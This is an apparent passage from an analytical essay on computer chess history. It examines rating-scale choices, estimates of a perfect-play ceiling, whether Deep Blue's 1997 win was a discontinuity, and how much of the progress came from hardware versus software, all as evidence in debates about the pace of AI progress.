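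Whether chess programs improved at a constant rate depends on the scale used to measure their strength. Some other claims about the record don't have this problem. For example, we can work out how long the climb took on any scale, because we need only the dates when machines matched a beginner and then the best human.

Changing the rating scale can change the size of a discontinuity measured in years, depending on which trend is fitted. If one converts the Swedish ratings to ExpElo and fits an exponential trend from 1984 to 2007, the 2008 jump is still a little over four years, because the conversion changes the trend and the jump in the same way. If one fits a straight line to the converted ratings instead, the average yearly gain is tiny compared with the gain in 2008, and the same jump becomes a discontinuity of about 108 years.

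AI Impacts' rules would normally prevent this, since they require researchers to treat an upward-curving series as exponential. That choice is reasonable here, because a straight line fits the converted ratings very badly. But the small size of the 2008 jump therefore depends on a judgement about the shape of the trend. That judgement is easy in chess, which has more than twenty years of fairly regular data, but it would be much harder in a field with five data points.

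### Perfect play as a ceiling

Felten also predicted that growth would soon stop on either scale. A player can't do better than always choosing a move that leads to the best achievable result, so there must be some rating that no player can exceed, which he calls the "Rating of God".

Felten's argument starts with a player, Alice, who makes a mistake on 1% of her moves. If a game lasts 50 moves, she makes one mistake every two games on average, which Felten simplifies to mean that half her games have no mistakes. In those games she averages half a point against a perfect opponent. Even if she loses all the rest, she scores 25%, which corresponds to a gap of about 190 Elo points, so perfect play can be rated at most about 200 points above her. The simplification slightly underestimates Alice, whose chance of playing 50 moves without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

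Felten relied on Regan's estimates of the ceiling, which Regan had made in two ways, one of them statistical. Stronger players make smaller errors on average, and Regan found that the relation between rating and error was very nearly a straight line, which he could extend to the rating at which errors vanish. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he suggested that this rating might be as low as 3600.

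The other argument was based on draws. It held that if Viswanathan Anand, who had just kept his world title with a rating of 2791, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating could not rise above 3500. The Elo formula gives a limit nearer 3590, but the principle is the same. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and even a few draws against a much weaker player lower a rating considerably. Interviewed for *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Regan said that engines rated 3200 or 3300 were approaching the limit.

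Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, replaced Anand with the best engines and guessed that slightly randomised versions of them could score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. Without the randomness, an opponent could predict an engine's moves, find a line in which it went wrong, and repeat it. The best engines were then rated about 3226 on the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) scale. A score of 10% to 15% corresponds to a gap of 300 to 380 points, so the ceiling on ratings would be between about 3530 and 3610.

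A commenter, Peter Gerdes, objected that perfect play does not necessarily earn the highest possible rating. A perfect player never turns a draw into a loss, but it may accept a draw against an opponent who would have blundered in a more difficult position. To maximise its rating, a player should choose positions in which its opponents are likely to go wrong. This also weakens Felten's argument about Alice, because her 1% error rate against ordinary opponents could rise against one that looked for her weaknesses.

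Regan replied that his claim already covered such opponents because it applied to any strategy. He said that a program scoring over 90% against a randomised Stockfish 8 would prove the claim wrong. No published match follows his exact conditions, but the Computer Chess Index ratings allow a rough comparison using Stockfish 9, the next version. They imply that Stockfish 18 should score 94% against it in short games, 87% in long games and 82% in very long ones. So Regan's guess looks wrong for fast chess but still plausible for slow chess, which he was mostly writing about.

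### Did ratings level off?

Felten put Stockfish's rating at around 3400, AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500 and perfect play at around 3600. With engines gaining 50 points a year, he thought ratings were likely to "flatline within a few years".

This calculation mixed two rating scales, which made it wrong regardless of how chess engines later developed. Regan had used TCEC ratings to defend his ceiling of 3500 to 3600, and the best version of Stockfish was rated 3226 on that scale. Felten compared the ceiling with a rating of 3400, close to what CCRL gave the same generation of engines. On the TCEC scale, which Regan preferred, engines could still gain 300 to 400 points, or six to eight years of progress.

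Felten's forecast was remarkably accurate for the Swedish list. The top rating rose 13 points in three years, from 3573 at the end of 2020 to 3586 at the end of 2023, when the testers closed the list with the leader still just below 3600.

Other measurements give different rates of improvement. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 470 points in short games, 338 in long games and 268 in very long ones between February 2018 and January 2026. In 2026, the Stockfish developers announced a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19. Chessdom notes that when the current version reached a TCEC rating of 3707, Stockfish 13, released four years earlier in February 2021, was rated 3522, a difference of about 45 points a year. After the following TCEC season, Chessdom again found the new Stockfish "palpably stronger" than the previous one.

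Growth on the index has slowed, though. In short games, Stockfish gained 96 points a year up to July 2021 and 31 a year afterwards. In very long games, the rate fell from 49 to 22. Part of the slowdown reflects the end of the one-off gain from neural evaluation, but engines near a ceiling would show the same pattern. Felten was probably right that growth would slow, but he expected it too early.

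The lists seem to disagree partly because of how the games begin. Two nearly perfect engines starting from the normal position will usually draw, and if every game is a draw, both get the same rating even if one is far more skilled. The encyclopedia article *Elo rating* explains that, beyond a certain strength, differences in skill only appear in games that start from a position one side can barely hold, where one small mistake loses.

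TCEC organisers choose the openings. Jeroen Noomen picked them for the final match of the 26th season, and the engines had almost no freedom to choose their own, according to *Season 26 superfinal statistics (2024)*. Only 52% of the games were drawn. Choosing the openings this way keeps the competition interesting and lets ratings keep rising, but it also means that a rating ceiling worked out for ordinary chess doesn't apply to TCEC ratings.

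By December 2022, the Swedish list had become much worse at separating the top engines. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12 (2022)* gives Stockfish 15 the same rating as Stockfish 13 after 480 games, while the Computer Chess Index puts Stockfish 15 ahead by 59 to 98 points. The margin of error for that many games is about 20 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

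Estimates of the ceiling have also become less precise. In his seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan puts it between 3500 and 4000. He calls a strategy "top-class" if it can score at least 25% against every possible opponent, and thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class in slow games, again with a little randomness. If Stockfish 17 is, no opponent could be rated more than about 200 points above it, which would put the ceiling in the 3800s.

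The statistical argument now looks much weaker than it did in 2012. Regan reports that extrapolating one measure of error to zero gives a rating of only 3193 for games from the second half of 2024, which is below the engines' current ratings. Extrapolating the rate at which players choose the engine's top-ranked move to 100% gives more than 5000. He explains the second figure by noting that top engines pick the same best move only about 75% of the time. He also warns that the engine analysis behind all these measurements has a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so any result above 3100 needs other evidence.

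Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, suggests an Elo ceiling of about 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argues that a strong enough engine can always steer the game to a draw, but he doesn't derive the number. One reader remembered calculating 3800 around 2010 from the rising share of draws in computer games, and now thought 3700 more likely. It is much safer to claim that a ceiling exists than to put it at any of these figures.

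A ceiling also affects what we can learn from the absence of jumps. In 1984 the best home program was some 2,000 points below any of these estimates, and in 2007 the gap was probably still at least 600 points. The Swedish list shows no ten-year jump in those years, although there was room for one. By 2018 its top program was rated 3502. If perfect play is at 3600 or even 3900 on that scale, no discovery could have produced a 500-point jump, so the smooth ratings since then are very weak evidence that progress in AI tends to be smooth.

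### Why ratings from different lists do not match

Felten's mix-up is easy to repeat because each group of testers sets the level of its own scale, so similar-looking lists can differ by hundreds of points. The Computer Chess Index, for example, rates Stockfish 18 at 3553 in short games, 3627 in long games and 3665 in very long ones. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the same engine at 3829 on one list with rearranged starting positions and 4093 on another. CCRL (2026) rated the slightly older Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games of ordinary chess. Someone who saw only the 4093 might think that an engine had passed Friedel's ceiling.

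Subtracting a constant wouldn't put these lists on a common scale, because the rating gaps between engines differ too. Stockfish 12 was rated 168 points above Stockfish 11 in short games and 90 points above it in very long ones. With more time to think, both versions make fewer mistakes and draw more often, which shrinks the gap. Faster hardware and more balanced openings should have a similar effect.

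The yearly rate of progress also depends on who is measuring. The Stockfish developers calculated in 2021 that their engine had gained about 80 points a year over five years, while the leaders of the Swedish list gained 42 a year over nearly the same period. Both figures can be correct, because the developers compared versions of one program and the Swedish testers compared the best of many.

The safest way to measure jumps is to use a single rating list and check whether its testers changed anything. Stockfish 18's ratings differ by 540 points between the lowest list and the highest. A chart that switched from one to the other would show a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the usual rate, even though no engine had improved.

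## Was Deep Blue's victory in 1997 a sudden advance?

The ratings of the machines that led up to Deep Blue show no sudden advance, though its victory over Kasparov surprised most people who watched it. Its builders' machines had been about a decade ahead of home programs since 1988, and both were improving at roughly the same rate.

### The two matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at the normal tournament pace. Time's *Kasparov* called this loss "species-defining". Kasparov then won three games and drew two, taking the match 4–2.

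Kasparov and Deep Blue played again in New York in May 1997, and Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½, with two wins, three draws and one loss. Newsweek titled its cover story for the match "The Brain's Last Stand". Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, described the grandmasters present as almost speechless, though partly because Kasparov had resigned the last game after only 19 moves. "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid," Kasparov said afterwards. Within a week he called the machine "far stronger than anybody expected", according to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997).

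Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. By the Elo formula, a player who scores four out of six is about 120 points stronger than the opponent. Hsu (1999) gives Kasparov's rating as about 2815 in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, so these experts expected Deep Blue to play at 2695 or below. Deep Blue scored 58%, which corresponds to a rating of about 2875. The experts were therefore wrong by at least 180 points, or between three and four years of progress at 50 points a year, which is a fairly small error for an event that newspapers treated as a turning point in history.

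Deep Blue's style of play surprised Kasparov as much as the result. In the second game, it passed up an obvious short-term gain for a quiet move that left him with no counterplay, and he hinted that a human had intervened. The move seems instead to have come from work on the evaluation function, which had taken up most of the team's time between the matches. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who helped with this work, had noticed that the machine exchanged pawns too early when this would open a file for a rook, so the programmers gave it credit for having the rook there beforehand. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team's own account, describes a feature of this kind and calls it critically important in the second game.

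Kasparov had prepared badly for such an opponent. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial chess programs. IBM had kept the new machine's games secret, so he had to judge it mainly by those programs.

### What forecasters had expected

In 1957 the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That would have required machines to gain about 200 rating points a year, four times their actual rate. In 1968 the Scottish champion David Levy bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within a decade. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in a match in which he lost only one game and drew another (Internet Chess Club, *A Chronology of Computer Chess*, 2025).

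In 1986, Levy extrapolated from the ratings of programs between 1967 and 1985 and projected that a program would reach world champion level in 1994, three years too early, according to a newsgroup discussion preserved in Hyatt (1993). Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, according to *Ray Kurzweil*, an AGIRecord page that scores old predictions. Experts who didn't extrapolate were sometimes much further off. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* says that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human. At the end of 1988, after a machine had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen, Kasparov said that a computer would never beat him or Anatoly Karpov.

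The most detailed forecasts were based on search depth. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his machine Belle play matches against copies of itself that searched deeper. Each extra ply was worth about 200 rating points, although the gains shrank beyond eight plies. Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations at the time had put world championship strength at 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue's full search reached an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes, which is close to that estimate, but Thompson was recalling it eight years after the match.

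By 1990, specialists with the same kind of data disagreed completely. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded, in a paper Regan quotes, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts, and its builders had added a great deal of chess knowledge, so it did not really refute Berliner's.

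The team published a more careful calculation before either match, in *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). They started from their earlier machine, Deep Thought, which lost both games of an exhibition match to Kasparov in 1989. Its rating was about 350 points below his, and they added another 200 points to the gap because he had studied its games. At around 200 points per ply, closing a 550-point gap would take three more plies. Each ply requires about six times the speed, so Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second would have to increase by a factor of 6³, to about 150 million. In 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches and won narrowly.

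Some of this accuracy was luck. The same paper suggested that a system with eight of the new chips might already match an unprepared Kasparov, but the 1996 machine had 216 of them and lost. People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Still, forecasters who extended a measured trend were mostly wrong by a few years, while Simon was wrong by thirty. This is some evidence for Christiano's view that curves can help predict important events, at least when the event is defined on the same scale as the curve.

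### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Hsu began the project in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He planned to put the part of the program that generates moves on a single custom chip. The resulting machine, ChipTest, led to Deep Thought, and IBM hired Hsu and some of his colleagues in 1989. By 1997 they had put almost a complete chess program on each chip. Thirty ordinary processors searched the first plies and passed the resulting positions to 480 of these chips, which searched the rest.

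The table combines the speeds given by Campbell and colleagues with the best available ratings.

| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 | none |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | 2552 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | close to 2600 by 1995 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | about 2680, from six games |
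| Deep Blue, 1997 version | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | about 2875, from six games |

The 1996 figure comes from applying the Elo formula to a score of two out of six against an opponent rated about 2800. From Deep Thought to the last Deep Blue, the machines gained 323 points in nine years, or 36 a year, which is ordinary for chess programs. Their speed rose about 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings, so they gained about 43 points per doubling, which is also ordinary.

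The last two ratings are very uncertain, because neither version of the full machine played any tournament-pace games except its six against Kasparov. Hsu himself said that the 2875 could not be taken too seriously. Another estimate starts from Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version with 24 chips. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, which put it above 2700. The full machine was about five times as fast, and at 50 points per doubling this adds a little over 100 points. So Deep Blue may have been slightly above 2800, about level with Kasparov.

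Regan's method of rating players by the quality of their moves gives Deep Blue 2915 for 1996, when it lost to Kasparov, and 2850 for 1997, when it won, each with a margin of about 200 points. It gives Kasparov only about 2600 in both matches. The method measures how closely a player's moves match those of a particular engine, so it may favour machines. The margins are also wide enough that the 1997 version could still have been considerably stronger, but the ratings don't support the idea that Deep Blue improved dramatically between the matches.

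### Why steady progress made a sudden headline

A machine either beats the world champion or doesn't, and a steadily improving one goes from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory within a few years. The next table shows an imaginary machine that starts at 2550, about Deep Thought's rating in 1988, and gains 50 points a year while its opponent stays at 2800. The last column is calculated with a third of the games drawn, as in the 1996 match.

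| Year | Machine's rating | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2550 | 19% | under 1% |
| 2 | 2650 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 2750 | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 2800 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 2850 | 57% | 58% |
| 8 | 2950 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 3050 | 81% | 99% |

The machine's chance of winning a match changes much more quickly than its expected score in a single game. Its chance of winning the match rises from 5% in the second year to 87% in the eighth, although nothing unusual happens to the machine in that time. When the two players are equally strong, the chance is 40% rather than 50% because a six-game match often ends in a tie.

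Even this change takes about six years, so people who could watch it would have some warning. But champions rarely played matches against machines. Kasparov played the team's machines in 1989, 1996 and 1997. In the seven years between the first two matches, a machine on the usual trend would have gained 350 rating points, enough to raise its expected score against him from 12% to 50%. Someone who followed only these matches would have seen Kasparov win easily, then win with more difficulty, then lose.

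The result also depended on Kasparov resigning the second game in a drawn position. If he had found the draw and every other result had stayed the same, he would have tied the match 3–3 instead of losing it. Deep Blue's performance rating would then have been 2815 instead of about 2875, a difference of little more than a year's progress.

Six games are too few to establish who was stronger. If the six results are treated as a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for Deep Blue's expected score is about 28% to 88%. Deep Blue could therefore have been anywhere from 160 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 350 points stronger, a span equal to ten years of progress. Under the table's assumptions, a machine 100 points weaker than the champion wins about one match in eight. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that Kasparov had played the better chess and that Deep Blue was not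 yet better than the best humans.

Steady improvement in ratings can therefore have sudden consequences if what people care about is whether a machine can beat the champion, or do a particular job better than the person who now does it. Yudkowsky made a similar point with the example of a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction. Deep Blue is an imperfect example, because the version that lost also had a large effect. IBM valued its free publicity at more than $250 million for the match Deep Blue lost and $500 million for the one it won. Publicity is an odd measure of a technology's impact, but by this measure the weaker machine had about half the impact of the stronger one, which is closer to what Christiano would expect.

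### How far ahead of the trend was it?

Whether Deep Blue was a sudden advance depends on which machines we compare it with. The best home program on the Swedish list at the end of 1997 was HIARCS 6.0, rated 2418. The table below compares Deep Blue's rating of 2875 with that rating and with the ratings Deep Blue's predecessors would have reached by May 1997 if they had gained 50 points a year.

| Starting point | Level expected in 1997 | Deep Blue's lead | In years of progress |
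|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 2552 in 1988 | 3002 | −127 | 2½ years behind |
| Deep Thought 2, 2600 in 1995 | 2700 | 175 | 3½ years ahead |
| Deep Blue, 2680 in 1996 | 2742 | 133 | 2½ years ahead |
| Best home program of 1997 | 2418 | 457 | 9 years ahead |

Deep Blue was between slightly behind and a few years ahead of the trend set by its own predecessors. The two estimates that put it ahead rely on ratings from six games, which could easily be wrong by more than the whole lead. In a chart from 1998, Moravec rated Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750, well below the trend. A longer comparison also shows no jump. Belle reached master level, about 2200, in 1982, and Deep Blue's rating of 2875 in 1997 represents an average gain of 45 points a year.

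Deep Blue's lead over home programs was much larger. The top program on the Swedish list did not pass 2875 until 2006, nine years after the match, which confirms that the lead was real. This lag accounts for the difference between the 40-year and 49-year figures for the climb.

Match results suggest a smaller lead. The commercial program Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, in 2002, and two other commercial programs drew with Kasparov in 2003. By that standard, home programs were five or six years behind. Hsu also reports 40 games in which systems with one to 24 of the chess chips scored 95% against top commercial programs, a lead of 300 to 500 points. He warned that the chips had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in their opponents, so the score is weak evidence of their strength against humans. All these estimates put the lead at five to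 ten years.

Yudkowsky's guess that the graph of engine quality "jumps a bit for Deep Blue" is right if Deep Blue is added to the Swedish list, where it produces a discontinuity of almost nine years, just under the threshold that AI Impacts calls substantial. The guess is wrong for a graph of the strongest machines of any kind, because the point for 1997 is close to the trend.

Deep Blue's lead over other programs began before IBM funded the project, so it is weak evidence that a well-funded project can leap ahead of everyone else. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, was rated 2552 in 1988, when the best program on the Swedish list was rated 1993. That 559-point lead amounted to about eleven years of progress, and the list did take until 1999 to pass 2552. The students who built Deep Thought had no budget like IBM's, and Hsu had designed its chip in about six months. After eight years at IBM,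 and with a supercomputer that Chabris prices at $2.5 million in *The Last Human Champion?*, the team led by 457 points. IBM's money kept the team ahead of home programs that were improving quickly, but it did not create or widen the lead.

People who judged computer chess by the programs they could buy were about a decade out of date in 1988 and somewhat less in 1997. This supports a weaker claim than the claim that progress came in leaps. A single project can stay far ahead of commercial products for years, and outsiders who look only at those products may be badly surprised even if the project improves steadily.

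IBM could probably have bought a bigger jump. Hsu wrote that anyone willing to pay could use the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue, because IBM had already built a supercomputer of the same type with over 4,000 processors. At 50 points per doubling, a hundredfold speedup would add about 330 points, or six to seven years of progress in one step. IBM had no reason to pay for that once it had beaten Kasparov, so this part of the record is smooth partly because of how much IBM was willing to spend on chess.

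## How much of the climb came from faster hardware?

Estimates of hardware's share of the progress in computer chess range from about a third to almost nine-tenths. Some of the spread comes from weak methods, and the rest comes from real variation in hardware's share, which depends on how well a program has to play. Twenty years of faster chips were more useful for winning the 1995 computer championship than twenty years of better programming. But no realistic amount of extra speed could have made up for the lack of better programming in a program meant to match the engines of 2015.

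### The same program at different speeds

The simplest way to measure the effect of hardware is to keep the program fixed and change its speed. Ken Thompson's matches between copies of Belle came close to this, because the copies differed only in search depth. In the first set of twenty-game matches, a copy searching three plies scored 4 points against one searching four, and a copy searching four plies scored 5½ against one searching five. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points, though after only twenty games either figure could easily be wrong by 100. Thompson then ran a larger set in which copies searching from four to nine plies all played one another.

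According to Grace, each extra ply of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. An extra ply takes about six times the speed, so each doubling of speed in that range added about 77 points.

In their book on computer chess, David Levy and Monty Newborn tried to confirm the estimate of 200 points per ply from the historical record. They found that between 1978 and 1989, the rating of the best programs rose by 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that if hardware accounted for all of that rise, programmers achieved roughly nothing in eleven years. Most of those programs were also rated above 2000, where the gains Thompson measured had already begun to shrink. More likely, hardware was adding less than 200 points a ply by then and better software made up the difference.

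Grace estimated in 2013 that hardware produced about half of all progress, but called the evidence very noisy. Part of that evidence, from the CCRL list, is a gain of 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware supplies 15 to 30 of the 50 points that programs gained each year, or 30% to 60%.

On the CCRL list, a version of Komodo from about 2013 was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, when both ran on equal hardware. Better software alone therefore added nearly 40 points a year on average. But almost all of that gain came in the 2008 jump, so Grace doubts that the rate holds for other periods.

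### Old and new programs on the same computer

Several chess programmers have tested software directly by running an old program and a new one on the same machine. They got opposite answers.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, found that its 2010 version was 360 points stronger than its 1995 version. He also found that each doubling of speed gave Crafty about 80 points. Computers had become about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings, so hardware should have added about 800 points. VandeWettering (2014) reports in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* that Hyatt thought the 360 and 800 figures were both too large but trusted their ratio. By that ratio, hardware produced about two-thirds of Crafty's progress.

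In the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, Kai Laskos described 3,200 games he ran between the engines Houdini 1.5 and Deep Shredder 9, which was slightly stronger than the leading program of 2002. He gave them a twentieth of a second per move to imitate a normal game on a computer 12 to 14 years older. Houdini scored 95.9%, a lead of 546 rating points. Laskos concluded that software had added about 60 points a year over nine years, and hardware about 35.

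Matthew Hull objected that Shredder was written for older processors and would run faster if rewritten for new ones. The test therefore counted a hardware gain as a software gain. Laskos allowed for an 80% speed-up over ten years, worth about 70 points, and reduced his estimate for software to 55 points a year, which is still about 60% of the total.

Both men's totals are too high. Laskos's two figures add up to 90 points a year and Hyatt's to 77, while the top programs on the Swedish list gained 50 to 60. Very fast games and games between closely related programs tend to exaggerate rating differences, so these tests are better evidence of hardware's share of the gain than of the number of points it added.

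The two men disagree mainly because they chose different programs. The programmer Uri Blass had already argued in *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 forum debate, that Hyatt's tests could only show what had helped Crafty. Blass pointed to Rybka 3, which drew a forty-game match with Zappa Mexico II and beat Deep Shredder 11 by a single point. Rybka ran on one 1.2 GHz processor and its opponents on four 2.4 GHz processors, which gave them eight times as many clock cycles. Hyatt called such comparisons amateurish, because there had been better and worse programs in 1995 too. But the climb through the human range is a record of the best program at each date, so comparing the best programs of different years seems right for this purpose.

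*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match meant to challenge two strong players' claim that faster computers explained all the real progress of the previous ten years. The engine Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone and played a top engine from 2006 running on a desktop computer fifty times as fast. According to Regan, the smartphone "trounced" the desktop. A fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings, so eight years of better software had been worth more than one doubling of speed every 17 months.

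### New software on old computers

The smartphone match raises the more ambitious question of how old a computer could be and still beat the world champion with a modern program. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tried to answer it with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine that did not use neural networks. A hardware overhang exists when existing computers could do far more with better software, and Hippke wanted to know how large the overhang in chess had been.

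Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and older engines. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could search, and used old benchmarks to work out which computers would have run it at each speed. At full speed in 2019, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. At the speed of a good home computer of 1997, a 300 MHz Pentium II, it still played at about 3000. The best home program of that year had a Swedish rating of 2418. The two ratings may not be on quite the same scale, but better software seems to have added about 600 points on the same machine.

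Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, which Hippke put at 2850, when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million. An ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to program it. Programs on home computers reached that level in 2006. Hippke puts the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

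In the 2008 debate with Hyatt and Blass, the engine author Don Dailey bet that a programmer who went back in time with everything known in 2008 could gain no more playing strength than by waiting a couple of years for computers to double in speed. Hippke's result suggests that he was badly wrong, although Stockfish 8 also drew on eight years of ideas developed after 2008.

The experiment slightly overstated how well old computers could have played. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which would have worked on a 486 but was almost unheard of at the time. He later estimated that memory and related advantages were worth about a factor of two, or a year and a half of hardware progress. Matching speeds to calendar years added an error of up to two years. With these corrections, the overhang might be eight years instead of ten, which is still large.

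The gap between old and new software also shrinks on older machines. Hippke found a smaller gap on the 386 processors of the late 1980s, and he suspects that very slow computers can't do much with any algorithm. Engines that rely on large neural networks lost more strength than others on slower hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source example, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to play at 3000 on hardware from the 1990s, and some old machines could not have run its network at all.

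Chess programmers used up the overhang of 1994 a little at a time over the next 22 years, as they wrote the predecessors of Stockfish 8. There was no sudden leap in ability of the kind the word "overhang" can suggest. The overhang is visible only because they did that work, and any field in which software improves will turn out to have had one when people look back. A sudden jump would require someone to find many years' worth of improvements at once. Hippke expects future algorithms to make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware too, but he is extrapolating from chess and said he would like to see this checked on other problems.

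### How much a doubling of speed is worth

In July 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment and measured how many rating points the engine lost with each halving of speed. Chess programmers commonly say that doubling the speed adds about 70 points. Hippke found that it added 14 at the highest speed he tested and several hundred at very low speeds.

Houdini 3, a leading engine of about 2013, had shown the same pattern when it played copies of itself that searched half as many positions per move. The table shows every second step and assumes a rating of 3200 for the fastest version, which searched about four million positions per move.

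| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1280 | 303 |
| 8,000 | 1863 | 237 |
| 32,000 | 2308 | 179 |
| 128,000 | 2643 | 136 |
| 512,000 | 2913 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 | 3121 | 79 |

A single figure of 50 or 70 points per doubling is therefore an average of gains that shrink as programs get stronger. Applying it to the whole range of human skill underestimates how much faster hardware helped weak programs and overestimates how much it helps strong ones.

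Houdini needs eight doublings of computing power to get from 1280, a little below an average player, to 2913, above Carlsen's peak. Stockfish 8 searches about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989 and 71 million on a good desktop processor from 2021, or one doubling every two years. At that pace, a program as good as Houdini would cross most of the human range in about sixteen years without anyone improving it. The actual time would be longer, because games between copies of one engine exaggerate rating gaps. Still, the real climb took four decades partly because programmers were learning how to use the hardware as it got faster.

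### Software adapted to bigger computers

Programmers write an engine for the computers of their own day, which complicates all these tests. A new engine may beat an old one on a modern machine because its ideas are better, or because only the new one was designed for a machine that size. Christiano's 2021 prize offer was about this problem, and he mainly wanted to measure the improvement that came from better ideas.

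In his post, Christiano proposed two matches to separate them. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up. In his invented example, the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, a hundredfold improvement, while the old engine might need 10,000 times that of the new hardware. The first match measures pure improvement at the task the old engine was built for, and the second adds the benefit of adaptation to modern hardware. He preferred to leave out opening books and endgame tables because people had used large computers to produce them.

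Christiano used Hippke's curves to answer the first question. He compared later progress against Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing. On this reading, Christiano wrote, software progress looks several times less important than hardware progress.

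The factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings in twenty years, so better software was worth one doubling of computing power about every three and a half years. A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so hardware doubled at least once every two years.

Christiano then asked what it would take to reach the level of 2015 instead of 1995. On that measure software looks far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Each increase in speed improves an old engine less, and the computing power needed becomes absurd long before the engine catches up. Both readings use the same data. Hardware gets most of the credit if the target is a level that old software could reach; otherwise software does.

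He thought the first reading was more informative about takeoff. A chess project that travelled back from 2015 to 1995 could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the computing power. That is a big advantage, but a rival with fifty times the budget could have cancelled it. He added that the ratio would be much more extreme with Deep Blue as the target. A rough calculation supports this. Stockfish 8 equals Kasparov on a machine roughly as powerful as a 75 MHz Pentium, on which it searches about 6,000 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million, about 20,000 times as many.

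Testing an old engine on new hardware was harder. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from the mid-1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that the gap is large but not how large. His *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore also compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one, while a good home processor became only eight times as fast over the same period. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three.

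An eightfold increase in speed was worth 189 rating points. The Stockfish team measured the whole gap at 631 points by testing its own versions, but such tests inflate differences, and a lower estimate is 379. Hardware therefore accounted for between 30% and 50% of the progress, and software for the rest.

Five doublings in eight years is one every 19 months, more than twice as fast as the one every three and a half years in the Fritz comparison. This doesn't mean software research had sped up, because the Stockfish test measures what an old engine needs to reach a modern level and so includes adaptation, and version 13 also had the new neural evaluation.

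Adaptation matters so much in chess because the same idea can be worth more on better hardware. In the 2008 forum debate, one participant argued that programs had learned to ignore so many bad moves that each extra ply multiplied their work by two, down from four in the early 1990s. At those rates, the saving is a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰, or about a million, in a search of 20 plies, but only 256 in a search of 8. Blass pointed out that engines which ignore more moves play worse at a given depth, so the real saving is smaller. It still grows with depth, and a faster computer searches deeper.

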